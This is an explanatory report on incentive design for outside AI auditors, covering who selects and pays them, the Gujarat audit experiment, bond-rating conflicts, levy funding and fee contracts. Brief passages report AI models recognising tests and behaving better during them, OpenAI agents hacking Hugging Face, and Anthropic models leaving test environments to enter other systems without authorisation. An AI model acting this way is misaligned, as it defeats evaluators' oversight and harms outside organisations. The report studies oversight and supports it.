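# Incentive Design for Third-Party AI Auditors and Assurance Providers

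## What AI auditors do and why their incentives matter

An AI auditor is an outside organisation that examines a company's AI systems or safety practices and reports a judgement that other people rely on. The company it examines, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, is called the developer. Customers, investors, insurers, regulators and anyone a failing system could hurt have reasons to want this judgement, but they can't easily form one themselves. Much of the evidence (how the developer trained a model, what went wrong in internal tests, who can copy the model's files) is confidential, and few outsiders could interpret it if they saw it. Shareholders have long relied on financial auditors for similar reasons.

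Some of these organisations call themselves evaluators, others assessors or verifiers, but for the purpose of studying incentives they are all auditors, because they are outsiders whose judgements other people act on. "Assurance provider" is a wider term for any outside body whose statement people take as evidence of safety, including certifiers and insurers that inspect a system before covering it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe auditors who would verify developers' safety and security claims and judge systems and practices against standards, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". This would be more demanding than most current assessments, which, they write, rely on public information and on products that anyone can use.

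### Four different jobs

The most familiar job is testing a model, in which evaluators give it questions or staged situations and study its responses. Some tests measure what the model can do, such as breaking into a computer network, and others look for behaviour that nobody asked for, such as lying. The September 2026 *Updates* from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, list one such test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research called it "very difficult" to make test results informative outside the settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave better during the test.

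A safety case is a developer's written argument, with evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptably low. Its reviewer starts from that argument instead of the model and assesses whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Anthropic publishes documents of this kind as risk reports. For a review in October 2025, the company gave METR private evidence through existing internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. Such a reviewer needs the developer's cooperation to see the evidence and often needs its consent to publish conclusions drawn from it. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the company's redactions limited how METR could communicate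 more detailed estimates.

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer met its legal duties. Little such work exists yet for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law required outside evaluation of the large developers, though California had just passed two laws that prepare for it. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organisations legally required to undergo an assessment are more likely to do the minimum.

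Auditors who investigate an incident use logs and interviews to trace a harm or near miss back to its causes. METR's *Featured Research* includes an August 2026 investigation of how OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on a computer by themselves) hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model that June. The same organisation can thus judge a developer's work before an incident and explain the failure afterwards, which gives it a reason to defend its earlier judgment. Nothing suggests that this swayed METR, but anyone writing a contract with an auditor has to allow for the possibility.

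Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, because a model can do harm before any customer uses it and poor governance can undermine good engineering. They define four levels of audit assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer only at the highest. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now. Auditors today therefore have to trust much of what the company they are auditing tells them.

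### Who does the work

Andrew Freedman told NPR that he estimates the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. He runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government would license or recognise to check AI developers.

METR is the most prominent of the donation-funded nonprofits. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). Donors may pay commitments over several years, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. It says it takes no money from AI companies and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. However, it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of their models.

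Vals AI is a for-profit evaluator that builds benchmarks, or standard tests, of how well models do the work of particular industries. CNBC reported that it grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million in August. Investors expect a return on that money, so a firm like this needs paying customers in a way that METR does not.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would bring in staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company with access much like an employee's. Accenture was already a commercial partner. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced that about 30,000 Accenture professionals would receive training on its Claude models, at least 600 times METR's full-time staff. A firm of that size can supply people quickly, but it also has far more business to lose if it annoys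 the developer. NPR found no mention of the commercial partnership in either company's press release about the evaluation work.

Insurers have a different reason to inspect AI systems, because they pay when things go wrong. The AI Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI systems, is an early example, and two of its people co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. The company also helped fund AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage founded to promote independent audits. By January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought for a staff of 14, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage expects insurers to demand evaluations before they write policies for developers or for firms that depend heavily on AI. So far, however, the work of nonprofits and consultancies on frontier systems is better documented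 than that of insurers.

### The principal-agent problem

In economics, a principal is a party that wants something done, and an agent is the party that does it, with its own interests and information. In an AI audit, the public is in effect the principal because it relies on the auditor's report. But the developer being audited usually hires the auditor and controls what the auditor can see.

Neither the developer nor outsiders can see how hard the auditor worked. The developer can count hours and read the test results, but when the auditor finds nothing, that may mean either that there was nothing to find or that the search was poor. Outsiders know even less. Waiting to see whether approved systems cause harm doesn't help much either. Suppose, for illustration, that ten in every thousand systems have a flaw that will cause serious harm within a year. A careful auditor catches eight of the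 ten and approves the other 992 systems, while a careless one catches two and approves 998. A year later, 99.8% of the systems the careful auditor approved have caused no serious harm, compared with 99.2% of those the careless auditor approved. A year without an incident is therefore almost no evidence of care. A serious incident is much stronger evidence of carelessness, because it is about four times as likely after a careless approval as after a careful one, but it comes too late for the people it hurts.

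This creates a risk of moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the consequences or cannot see the effort. For example, a cyclist with full theft insurance may stop locking the bicycle. Similarly, an auditor paid a flat fee may rerun last year's tests on this year's model.

A quasi-rent is what a party earns from a continuing relationship above what it could earn elsewhere. If an auditor makes $500,000 a year from one developer and the same staff could make $350,000 from other clients, the quasi-rent is $150,000 a year. The auditor would lose that amount if the developer dropped it, so the quasi-rent is a rough measure of how much pressure the developer can apply.

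Hold-up occurs when one party demands better terms because the other has become dependent on it and lacks alternatives. Either side of an audit can do this. A developer can cut the fee after the auditor has spent months building tools that work only on that developer's systems, and an auditor can raise its price when the developer needs a signature before a release date.

Auditors can face these incentives even when AI companies don't pay them. NPR reported that METR, which refuses fees, has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both of the state's new auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". The disclosure and the second-hand remark show that auditors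 feel this pressure, but not how much it affects their reports.

Developers also differ in what they want from an auditor. A company that expects to pay heavily for any accidents it causes has good reason to want a careful auditor, while a company racing competitors to release may settle for a quick one. Much of the design problem is making careful audits more worthwhile than quick ones for both developers and auditors.

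### From selection to claims

An audit relationship runs through seven stages, though many never get past the fourth.

1. Selection: somebody picks the auditor, and today that is usually the developer.
2. Fee: the two sides agree what the auditor earns, when, and whether anything it finds can change the sum.
3. Access: the developer opens some of its models, records and staff to the auditor for a limited time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before release and got four, according to its disclosure in NPR's report. The voluntary standard behind that disclosure puts the time often necessary at 20 business days or more.
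4. Report: the auditor writes up its findings, and someone decides how much of them the public may read.
5. Incident: a system causes harm or nearly does, perhaps long after the report and in a version that the auditor never saw.
6. Investigation: the developer, its insurer or a regulator urgently needs to know what happened.
7. Claims: injured people, customers and authorities seek damages, insurance payments or fines, and the audit report may become evidence.

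Until the auditor reports, the developer has more leverage because it controls the release date and the auditor's access, and can often turn to another auditor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and Dave Kasten of the evaluation nonprofit Palisade Research said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. The auditor weighs the likely loss of future work or access for being strict against the small chance that anyone will discover a weak audit.

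An incident can reverse this. The developer can no longer wait, because customers and regulators want an explanation, and only a handful of organisations may know its systems well enough to give one. Those organisations can charge more than the service costs to provide. The excess is a post-incident rent, a payment that a party can demand because an incident has left the other side without alternatives. An incident also makes candour harder, because the auditor that approved the system would prefer a cause outside the scope of its audit, and the developer knows that anything it hands over could be used in a lawsuit.

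It is uncertain how often anyone would extract such a rent from an AI developer. It did not happen in the best-known case, the Hugging Face investigation, for which METR accepted no payment from OpenAI. But METR is funded by donations, and a commercial firm would have been more tempted to charge a high price. Contracts and insurance agreed before any party knows who will need whom might remove the opportunity. The alternative is to rely on fines and lawsuits after the harm, which may encourage care beforehand but do not alone ensure that a developer can hire an investigator at a fair price.

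### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Few people outside the field paid much attention to AI auditing until the summer of 2026. In July, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion that its investigation linked to an OpenAI model being tested for hacking ability, according to Business Standard's *AGI safety paradox*. Anthropic then reported four cases in which its models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced models and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea.

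On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies agreed to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether their safety controls work. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* noted that the accord cannot be enforced in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* reported that it also establishes no common auditor or single testing method. CNBC found that the evaluators' funding, access and reporting lines were unsettled. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now, but has said that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

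## Choosing who selects and pays the auditor

Anthropic chose Accenture to supply its embedded evaluators and pays for them. This arrangement, in which the audited company selects and pays its own auditor, is usually called auditee-pays. The developer can also drop the auditor next time. Whoever sets up an audit can give these three powers to different parties, and the power to choose and drop the auditor probably matters more than who pays.

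### Five sources of money

Funding for an AI audit can come from the developer, donors, a pooled levy (a charge on all developers that goes into one fund), a public body or an insurer. Who selects the auditor, and what bias results, tends to depend on who pays.

| Who pays | Who usually selects | Who can dismiss | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer | The developer | Leniency, because the auditor wants the next contract |
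| Donors | The auditor offers and the developer accepts | Donors can stop the money, and the developer can stop the access | Attention to the donors' worries, and tact towards developers |
| Pooled levy | The fund's managers | The fund's managers | Deference to whoever controls the fund |
| Public body | A government agency | The agency or its ministers | Political pressure, which can push either way |
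| Insurer | The insurer | The insurer | Attention to harms the policy covers, and neglect of the rest |

The table pairs selection with payment, but they can be separated, and a reform that changes only who pays may have little effect. Suppose an annual audit costs $1 million. If the developer pays and also picks the auditor, a strict report may cost the auditor next year's fee. If the developer pays but a regulator picks the auditor, the auditor doesn't lose the fee by being strict. If a public fund pays but the developer picks the auditor, the auditor has as much reason to please the developer as it had under auditee-pays.

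Stein, Gandhi and colleagues make a similar argument in *Public vs Private Bodies*, based on a comparison of auditing in nine industries. They expect an auditor to be lenient if it depends on the audited company for reappointment, and to care about quality if it depends on a public authority. These are idealised types, and the comparison did not measure how well the audits worked. They also warn that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest in practice, for example because they do consulting work as well.

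### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when audited companies lose the power to choose and pay their auditors comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit, because public inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons of the year, measure the pollution and report to both the plant and the regulator.

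The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant. Many auditors apparently skipped some measurements.

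Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have an audit. By lottery, 233 of them came under new rules and 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

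1. The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks and without announcing the visit. A second, independent test of this kind is a back-check.
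4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also arranged back-checks at some of the plants under the old rules, which showed how inaccurate the ordinary audits were. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for suspended particulates, the fine dust in chimney gas, but 59% of the back-check readings were over the limit. Auditors put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

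The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so it is unlikely that the improvement came from better auditors joining the scheme. However, auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% of readings in the back-checks, so some of them were probably still understating pollution.

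The new rules made audits far more honest and pollution somewhat lower. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Most of the fall was in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

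Pollution fell because the regulator was willing to act on the reports. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten, and it kept its harshest penalties for the worst readings. Without the threat of punishment, honest reports would have given the plants little reason to clean up.

### What the experiment leaves open

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and back-checks together, so nobody can tell from the experiment how much each contributed. They added pay for accuracy a year later, and the pollution levels auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group just as it started. Accuracy pay seems to have had an effect of its own, but this is a comparison between two years, and something else may also have changed.

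They also doubt that the parts would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, they could choose a lenient one even if the fees came from a central pool. Randomly assigned auditors would still skip measurements if the fee didn't cover them. And without back-checks, a plant could cancel out the effect of better pay with a bribe.

The package also dealt with a form of hold-up, in which an auditor whom a plant cannot replace could demand extra money for a clean report. Duflo and colleagues point out that an assigned auditor on a fixed fee cannot do this, because someone else has already set the price. The experiment did not measure this effect separately. Agreeing on an investigator's price before an incident applies the same idea.

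Several features of the Gujarat scheme have no counterpart in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all certified for roughly the same job, and more volunteered than the scheme needed. The AI field has a few dozen organisations with quite different skills, so a random draw could send a team of biologists to examine how a company monitors its coding agents. A regulator could instead draw from a shortlist of two or three suitable auditors, but a developer could easily stay on good terms with all of them.

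Measurement is a bigger obstacle, because there is no agreed way to measure the true risk of an AI system. Two competent teams that sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers, but two careful evaluators may honestly disagree about an AI system's risk. A back-check can still show whether the auditor ran the tests it claims to have run and whether someone else can reproduce the scores, but it can't as easily show that the auditor's overall judgement was too lenient. Anyone able to re-test a frontier model today is also likely to be a competitor or close colleague of the first auditor, whereas the colleges that did the back-checks in Gujarat were barred from auditing the plants in the sample and so had no stake in that market.

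Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. But the same audit firms, with the same staff and training, reported differently when the plant no longer chose and paid them, and that result doesn't depend on measuring pollution or on the number of auditors. It would be surprising if AI auditors were unaffected by who chooses and pays them.

### Bond ratings before and after 1974

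A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Two large American agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), once charged investors for their ratings. Moody's started charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For about four years, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, and both rated the same bonds.

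*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. Once S&P also charged issuers, its ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category (a full category is the step from A to AA, for example), which closed the gap. The higher ratings lowered issuers' interest rates by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, worth about $51,000 a year in 1974.

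The comparison with Moody's makes it unlikely that S&P's ratings rose because bonds in general had become safer. It doesn't show which agency had been right, because an agency paid by investors might be too harsh. But if S&P had only been correcting its own harshness, it would probably have raised ratings across the board. In the journal version of the study, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. S&P had most to earn from the first group, and issuers in the second had most to gain from a better grade. This pattern is hard to explain without a conflict of interest.

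Rating agencies still charged issuers before the 2008 financial crisis, so the banks that packaged loans into securities paid for the ratings. Scholl, in the opinion piece *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, says that a bank that didn't get the top grade, AAA, from one agency would go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government certification, as independent verification organisations would. They were penalised about a decade later, and never heavily enough to threaten their survival, whereas an agency that refused to give banks the grades they wanted would have lost business at once.

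Payment by issuers can't be the whole explanation, since issuers had by then been paying the agencies for more than thirty years without a comparable disaster. Pressure from owners may have made the problem worse. Moody's employees testified to Congress that the company's culture shifted toward revenue and market share after it went public. An AI evaluator that raises money from investors could shift in the same way, whoever pays for its audits.

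The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends the issuer-pays model. It argues that ratings under this model are a stronger and less biased signal than investor-paid or government-sponsored ones, and that higher-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years, even in the mortgage markets at the centre of the crisis. This shows that the agencies could rank securities by risk, but not that their grades were accurate. If every grade were too generous, AAA securities could still default least often while their owners lost far more than the rating implied. Someone deciding whether to release an AI model needs to know how dangerous it is, not only how it ranks against other models.

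Regulators tried to fix the issuer-pays model without changing who pays. Duflo and colleagues note that in 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement under which credit rating agencies would take payment up front. An issuer then can't withhold the fee because it dislikes the rating, but it can still hire a different agency next time.

### What AI developers give their auditors

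OpenAI similarly says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers compensation to all its outside assessors and that no payment depends on the results. The compensation can be money, credits for using its models, or both, and some assessors decline it. An assessor therefore gets no bonus for a favourable report, but OpenAI, too, still decides whom to invite again. The contract excerpts published with this policy also class the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an assessor who signed them would need OpenAI's permission to disclose what it had earned.

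METR, by contrast, accepts free access and tokens but no fees. An older fundraising appeal, METR's *FYI*, left open the possibility of accepting gifts, within limits, from individual employees of AI companies, but METR now refuses donations from anyone who works at a frontier AI company.

Donors have replaced the developer as METR's payer, but the developer still selects the auditor. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023 and marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three had no company involvement and covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. Donations can pay for METR's staff to evaluate an unreleased model, but only the developer can give them access to it.

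METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is frank about how this affects its work. METR says it had a relatively high bar for contesting the redactions companies wanted, and that it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful auditor might make some of these choices anyway. But all of them made the report more acceptable to the companies, and METR made them even though it had no fee at stake.

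OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would work inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord. OpenAI's protocols for the programme cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts.

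Less is known about payment. METR's own policy rules out a fee. If OpenAI still follows its 2025 policy, it offered to pay the other three as well, but it is unclear whether they accepted or how much they get.

An auditor may have more money at stake than its fee. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that this seems a lot like contract work. It also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign that Goodfire wants to stay independent. But if an auditor's owners might one day sell the firm to the company it audits, the possible sale would matter to them much more than any audit fee, and a rule about fees wouldn't cover it.

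### The case for letting developers pay

The auditee-pays model is common worldwide and has several advantages. It is fast, because a developer can call an auditor as soon as a model is ready, while a public authority may have to run a tender first. Stein and colleagues describe public tendering as inflexible and the market of company-selected auditors as flexible. The developer also knows its own systems, so it can tell which outside team has the right skills for a particular test. Finally, fees grow with the work, so if the number of models that need an audit doubles, auditors' income roughly doubles and they can hire more staff.

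Supporters of independent verification organisations also argue that competition for clients would push auditors to develop better tests. Scholl replies that auditors would instead compete on speed and price, and would do the minimum the government requires. He also points out that random assignment, the usual way to stop clients shopping around, would remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. This seems to be a real drawback of the Gujarat design. It matters more for AI, where auditors are still developing their methods, than for measuring dust, where the method is settled. A public authority could reduce the problem by giving more assignments to auditors whose earlier work proved sound, but it would need a way to judge that work.

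Donations avoid these problems, but they can't easily fund the whole field. METR wrote in its appeal that it has to compete with AI companies for staff, and that fundraising limits its recruiting to some degree. The large commitments it raised in 2026 must have eased this, but auditors without its strong reputation may not be able to raise as much. Donors also fund what they care about. METR concentrates on loss of control, and donors who worry about that may have little interest in paying for routine audits of a minor developer's privacy or fraud controls, which nobody else would have to fund.

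A public body could fill such gaps, and it wouldn't depend on the developer's goodwill if the law gave it access. But it would need enough staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. They propose that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that examine the model's internals. Private auditors would test the model from the outside and audit governance and security, with public oversight. This division makes sense because an auditor's independence matters most where a mistake would be most harmful and few outsiders could spot it.

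### A levy with numbers

A pooled fund is meant to have developers pay for audits while someone else chooses the auditor. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each leading company could pay 0.05% of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI into a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They estimate capital expenditure at the top companies at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay $9.5 million to $50 million, which they say is roughly what large listed companies pay for a financial audit.

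Suppose five developers spend $20 billion, $20 billion, $40 billion, $80 billion and $100 billion a year. They would pay $10 million, $10 million, $20 million, $40 million and $50 million into the fund, for a total of $130 million. If the fund spends 10% on administration and 20% on back-checks, it has $91 million left for audits, or $18.2 million per developer. That is more than METR received in contributions in all of 2024, so the fund could pay for a year of METR's 2024 operations at each developer. The number of qualified auditors would probably limit the fund's audits before money did.

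Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding. The plan is weak if membership is voluntary, because a developer can't dismiss its auditor but can leave the fund. The largest contributor in the example pays 38% of the total, so the fund's managers would hesitate to assign it an auditor it dislikes. A legal duty to pay would remove most of the threat of withdrawal.

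A charge based on capital expenditure would fall much less heavily on a developer that rents its computers than on one that builds its own data centres, even if both train equally powerful models. A charge based on computing spending, whether the developer owns or rents the machines, would be harder to avoid.

A fund also has to decide which auditors did good work, and it can't observe their effort any better than a developer can. Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating out an assessor that works with a single company after a set period, to keep the two from becoming too close. Gujarat had a rotation rule under its old system, but false reporting was still widespread. Rotation probably helps only if someone other than the developer picks the replacement.

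Until a fund exists, a developer could deposit the fee with a neutral body, which would choose the auditor from a list of qualified ones and appoint it for several audits in a row. The developer would still pay, and could still object to an auditor that works for a competitor, but it could no longer end the appointment because of a bad report. Brundage and colleagues propose rules that would fit this arrangement: compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for favourable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and industry.

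### Signs of a captured selection process

A developer can capture a selection process that looks independent on paper. This is easiest to spot in the developer's control over individual people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI can, in many cases, approve each member of the outside research teams and choose which employees they speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) A developer may have a good security reason to refuse someone, but it should have to give that reason to a third party. It is a bad sign if the people it refuses tend to be its critics.

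It is another warning sign if a developer gives different auditors different terms, because it can give the most time and access to the team it finds easiest to deal with. Mother Jones describes such differences among OpenAI's four assessors, although they are also doing different jobs. It is also a warning sign if the developer narrows the terms after promising them publicly. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had offered.

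Financial records can reveal some signs of unreliable auditing. In Gujarat, the usual price of an audit was lower than the cost of doing one, a clear sign that auditors were skipping the work. An auditor also has a lot to lose from a strict report if it earns most of its income from one developer, holds shares in that developer or sells it other services. Koivula and Tlaie note that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning millions in consulting fees from Enron when it overlooked the signs of fraud.

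Other signs only appear over several audits. Results that keep landing just inside a threshold, as they did in Gujarat, deserve a second test. So do the results of a developer that changes auditor soon after a critical report. The auditors that a developer turned down are harder to identify because they publish nothing. A regulator or insurer can ask the developer to list every organisation it considered, the terms it offered each and the reasons for its choice.

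## Setting fees, terms and penalties so that honest reporting pays

An auditor chosen by a regulator or a pooled fund still decides how hard to look and what to report, and its contract affects both decisions. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment model for frontier AI audits, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives to having the auditee pay work. But economists have studied similar problems in policing and financial auditing since the 1970s, and their models help in choosing a fee, a contract length and a penalty.

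### What each kind of fee rewards

Suppose a careful audit costs the auditor $1.5 million and a quick one costs $700,000. With a fixed fee of $2 million, the auditor profits by $500,000 from careful work and $1.3 million from quick work. It has no direct stake in whether the model passes, but it has an incentive to do as little work as it can without facing consequences. Accounting Today's *Profit vs. audit integrity* raises the same concern about financial auditors, who may base the depth of an audit on the fee.

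An hourly fee removes the reward for cutting corners. If the auditor charges a third more than its costs, it earns $500,000 from careful work and about $233,000 from quick work. But the auditor now has a reason to spend more time even when it isn't useful, and the developer can't easily tell whether a test took long because it was hard or because the auditor was slow. Capping the hours controls the cost, but the auditor may then stop just as it is getting close to a problem.

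A fee that depends on a pass creates the worst incentive. If the developer pays $2 million for a pass and nothing otherwise, an auditor that has spent $1.5 million on the work loses all its revenue by reporting a defect. It will want to find no defects, which is easiest if it doesn't look for them. A bonus for finishing in time for the developer's release date has a similar but weaker effect.

A bounty for each defect encourages the auditor to find defects, but it may also exaggerate trivial ones. It loses money on a safe system however carefully it works. A penalty for each missed defect encourages the auditor to catch serious problems, but it may protect itself by reporting every doubt as a defect or by accepting only a scope so narrow that there is little to miss.

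There is also a case against relying heavily on rewards and penalties. *Honesty may be more efficient than incentives in organisations* (2026) describes research at the University of Technology Sydney and suggests that fixed salaries may work better in roles that depend on truthfulness, and that too many incentives signal distrust and can weaken honesty. The research is about people inside organisations, and an audit firm's owners may care more about profit than its staff do. Still, it is a reason to start with a fixed fee that covers careful work and add only the incentives the contract needs.

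### Why auditors bid below cost

The fee for this year's audit is often a small part of what an auditor can gain or lose. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, explained why auditors bid below cost for a first engagement. As Simunic and Stein (1986) describe her argument in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, an auditor's costs fall as it gets to know a client, and in later years it can charge more than those costs. The difference is a quasi-rent. Auditors foresee these profits and compete for them by cutting their first bid.

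Suppose the first audit of a developer costs the auditor $5.5 million, because it has to build tools and learn how the company works, and each later audit costs $1.5 million. The auditor expects to renew the contract eight times at $2 million a year, for a total profit of $4 million on the renewals. Competition could push the first bid down to $1.5 million. The winner would then lose $4 million in the first year and earn it back over the next eight.

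The pressure on the auditor to please the developer comes from the profits still ahead, not from the loss on its low first bid. Once the auditor has spent the $4 million, nothing it reports can bring the money back. An auditor that had bid a full price would want the later profits just as much, so a rule against low first bids would do little for independence. A regulator would do better to look at how easily the developer can take those profits away.

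But DeAngelo also argued that having many clients can make an auditor more independent, because an auditor that covers up for one client risks losing the others if anyone finds out. The profits it expects from those other clients act as a "collateral bond", so large audit firms should be more independent than small ones. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. A significant learning curve seems likely in AI auditing, where a new auditor needs tools and security arrangements for each developer, although some of what it learns will go out of date with the next model.

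*Does Size Matter?* (2000) found some support for the idea that reputation matters more to auditors than a big client's fees. Among companies that might be in financial distress, auditors were more likely to give large clients a going-concern report, which warns that the company may not survive. But reputation only keeps auditors honest if other clients want an honest auditor. If AI developers mostly want quick approval, a reputation for leniency might attract some of them.

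### The condition for honest reporting

Suppose an auditor has found a serious defect and must decide whether to report it. Four quantities matter:

- V is the value of the future work it expects from the developer.
- d is the chance that an honest report loses that work.
- q is the chance that someone exposes the auditor if it hides the defect.
- P is everything the auditor would then lose, including future work, other clients and any penalty.

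If the auditor reports the defect, it can expect to keep (1 − d) × V. If it hides the defect, it can expect V − q × P. Honesty pays at least as well when

(1 − d) × V ≥ V − q × P,

which simplifies to **q × P ≥ d × V**.

In the example above, the auditor earns $500,000 a year and expects eight renewals, so V is $4 million before discounting. If an honest report has a 60% chance of losing the developer's business, honesty costs the auditor $2.4 million on average. With a 10% chance of exposure, P must be at least $24 million. If back-checks raise that chance to 40%, the minimum falls to $6 million. Discounting future profits at 10% a year would lower V to about $2.7 million and the two minimums for P to about $16 million and $4 million.

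P can include lost business as well as fines. If exposure ends the contract, the auditor loses the $4 million of future work. Other penalties and lost business must then total at least $2 million if the chance of exposure is 40%, or $20 million if it is 10%. For the $20 million to come entirely from lost business, the auditor would need five other clients, each worth as much as the first, and all of them would have to leave. It would then be auditing six developers, as many companies as signed the White House Accord. DeAngelo's collateral bond is therefore unlikely to be enough in frontier AI unless exposure is much more likely than 10%.

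A contract that the developer can't cancel makes the condition easier to meet by lowering the cost of honesty. If it lowers d from 60% to 5%, honesty costs only $200,000, and P only has to be $2 million even with a 10% chance of exposure. The fear of losing the contract would then be enough. But d only falls this far if the developer can't retaliate in other ways, for example by withdrawing access or cancelling other business with the auditor.

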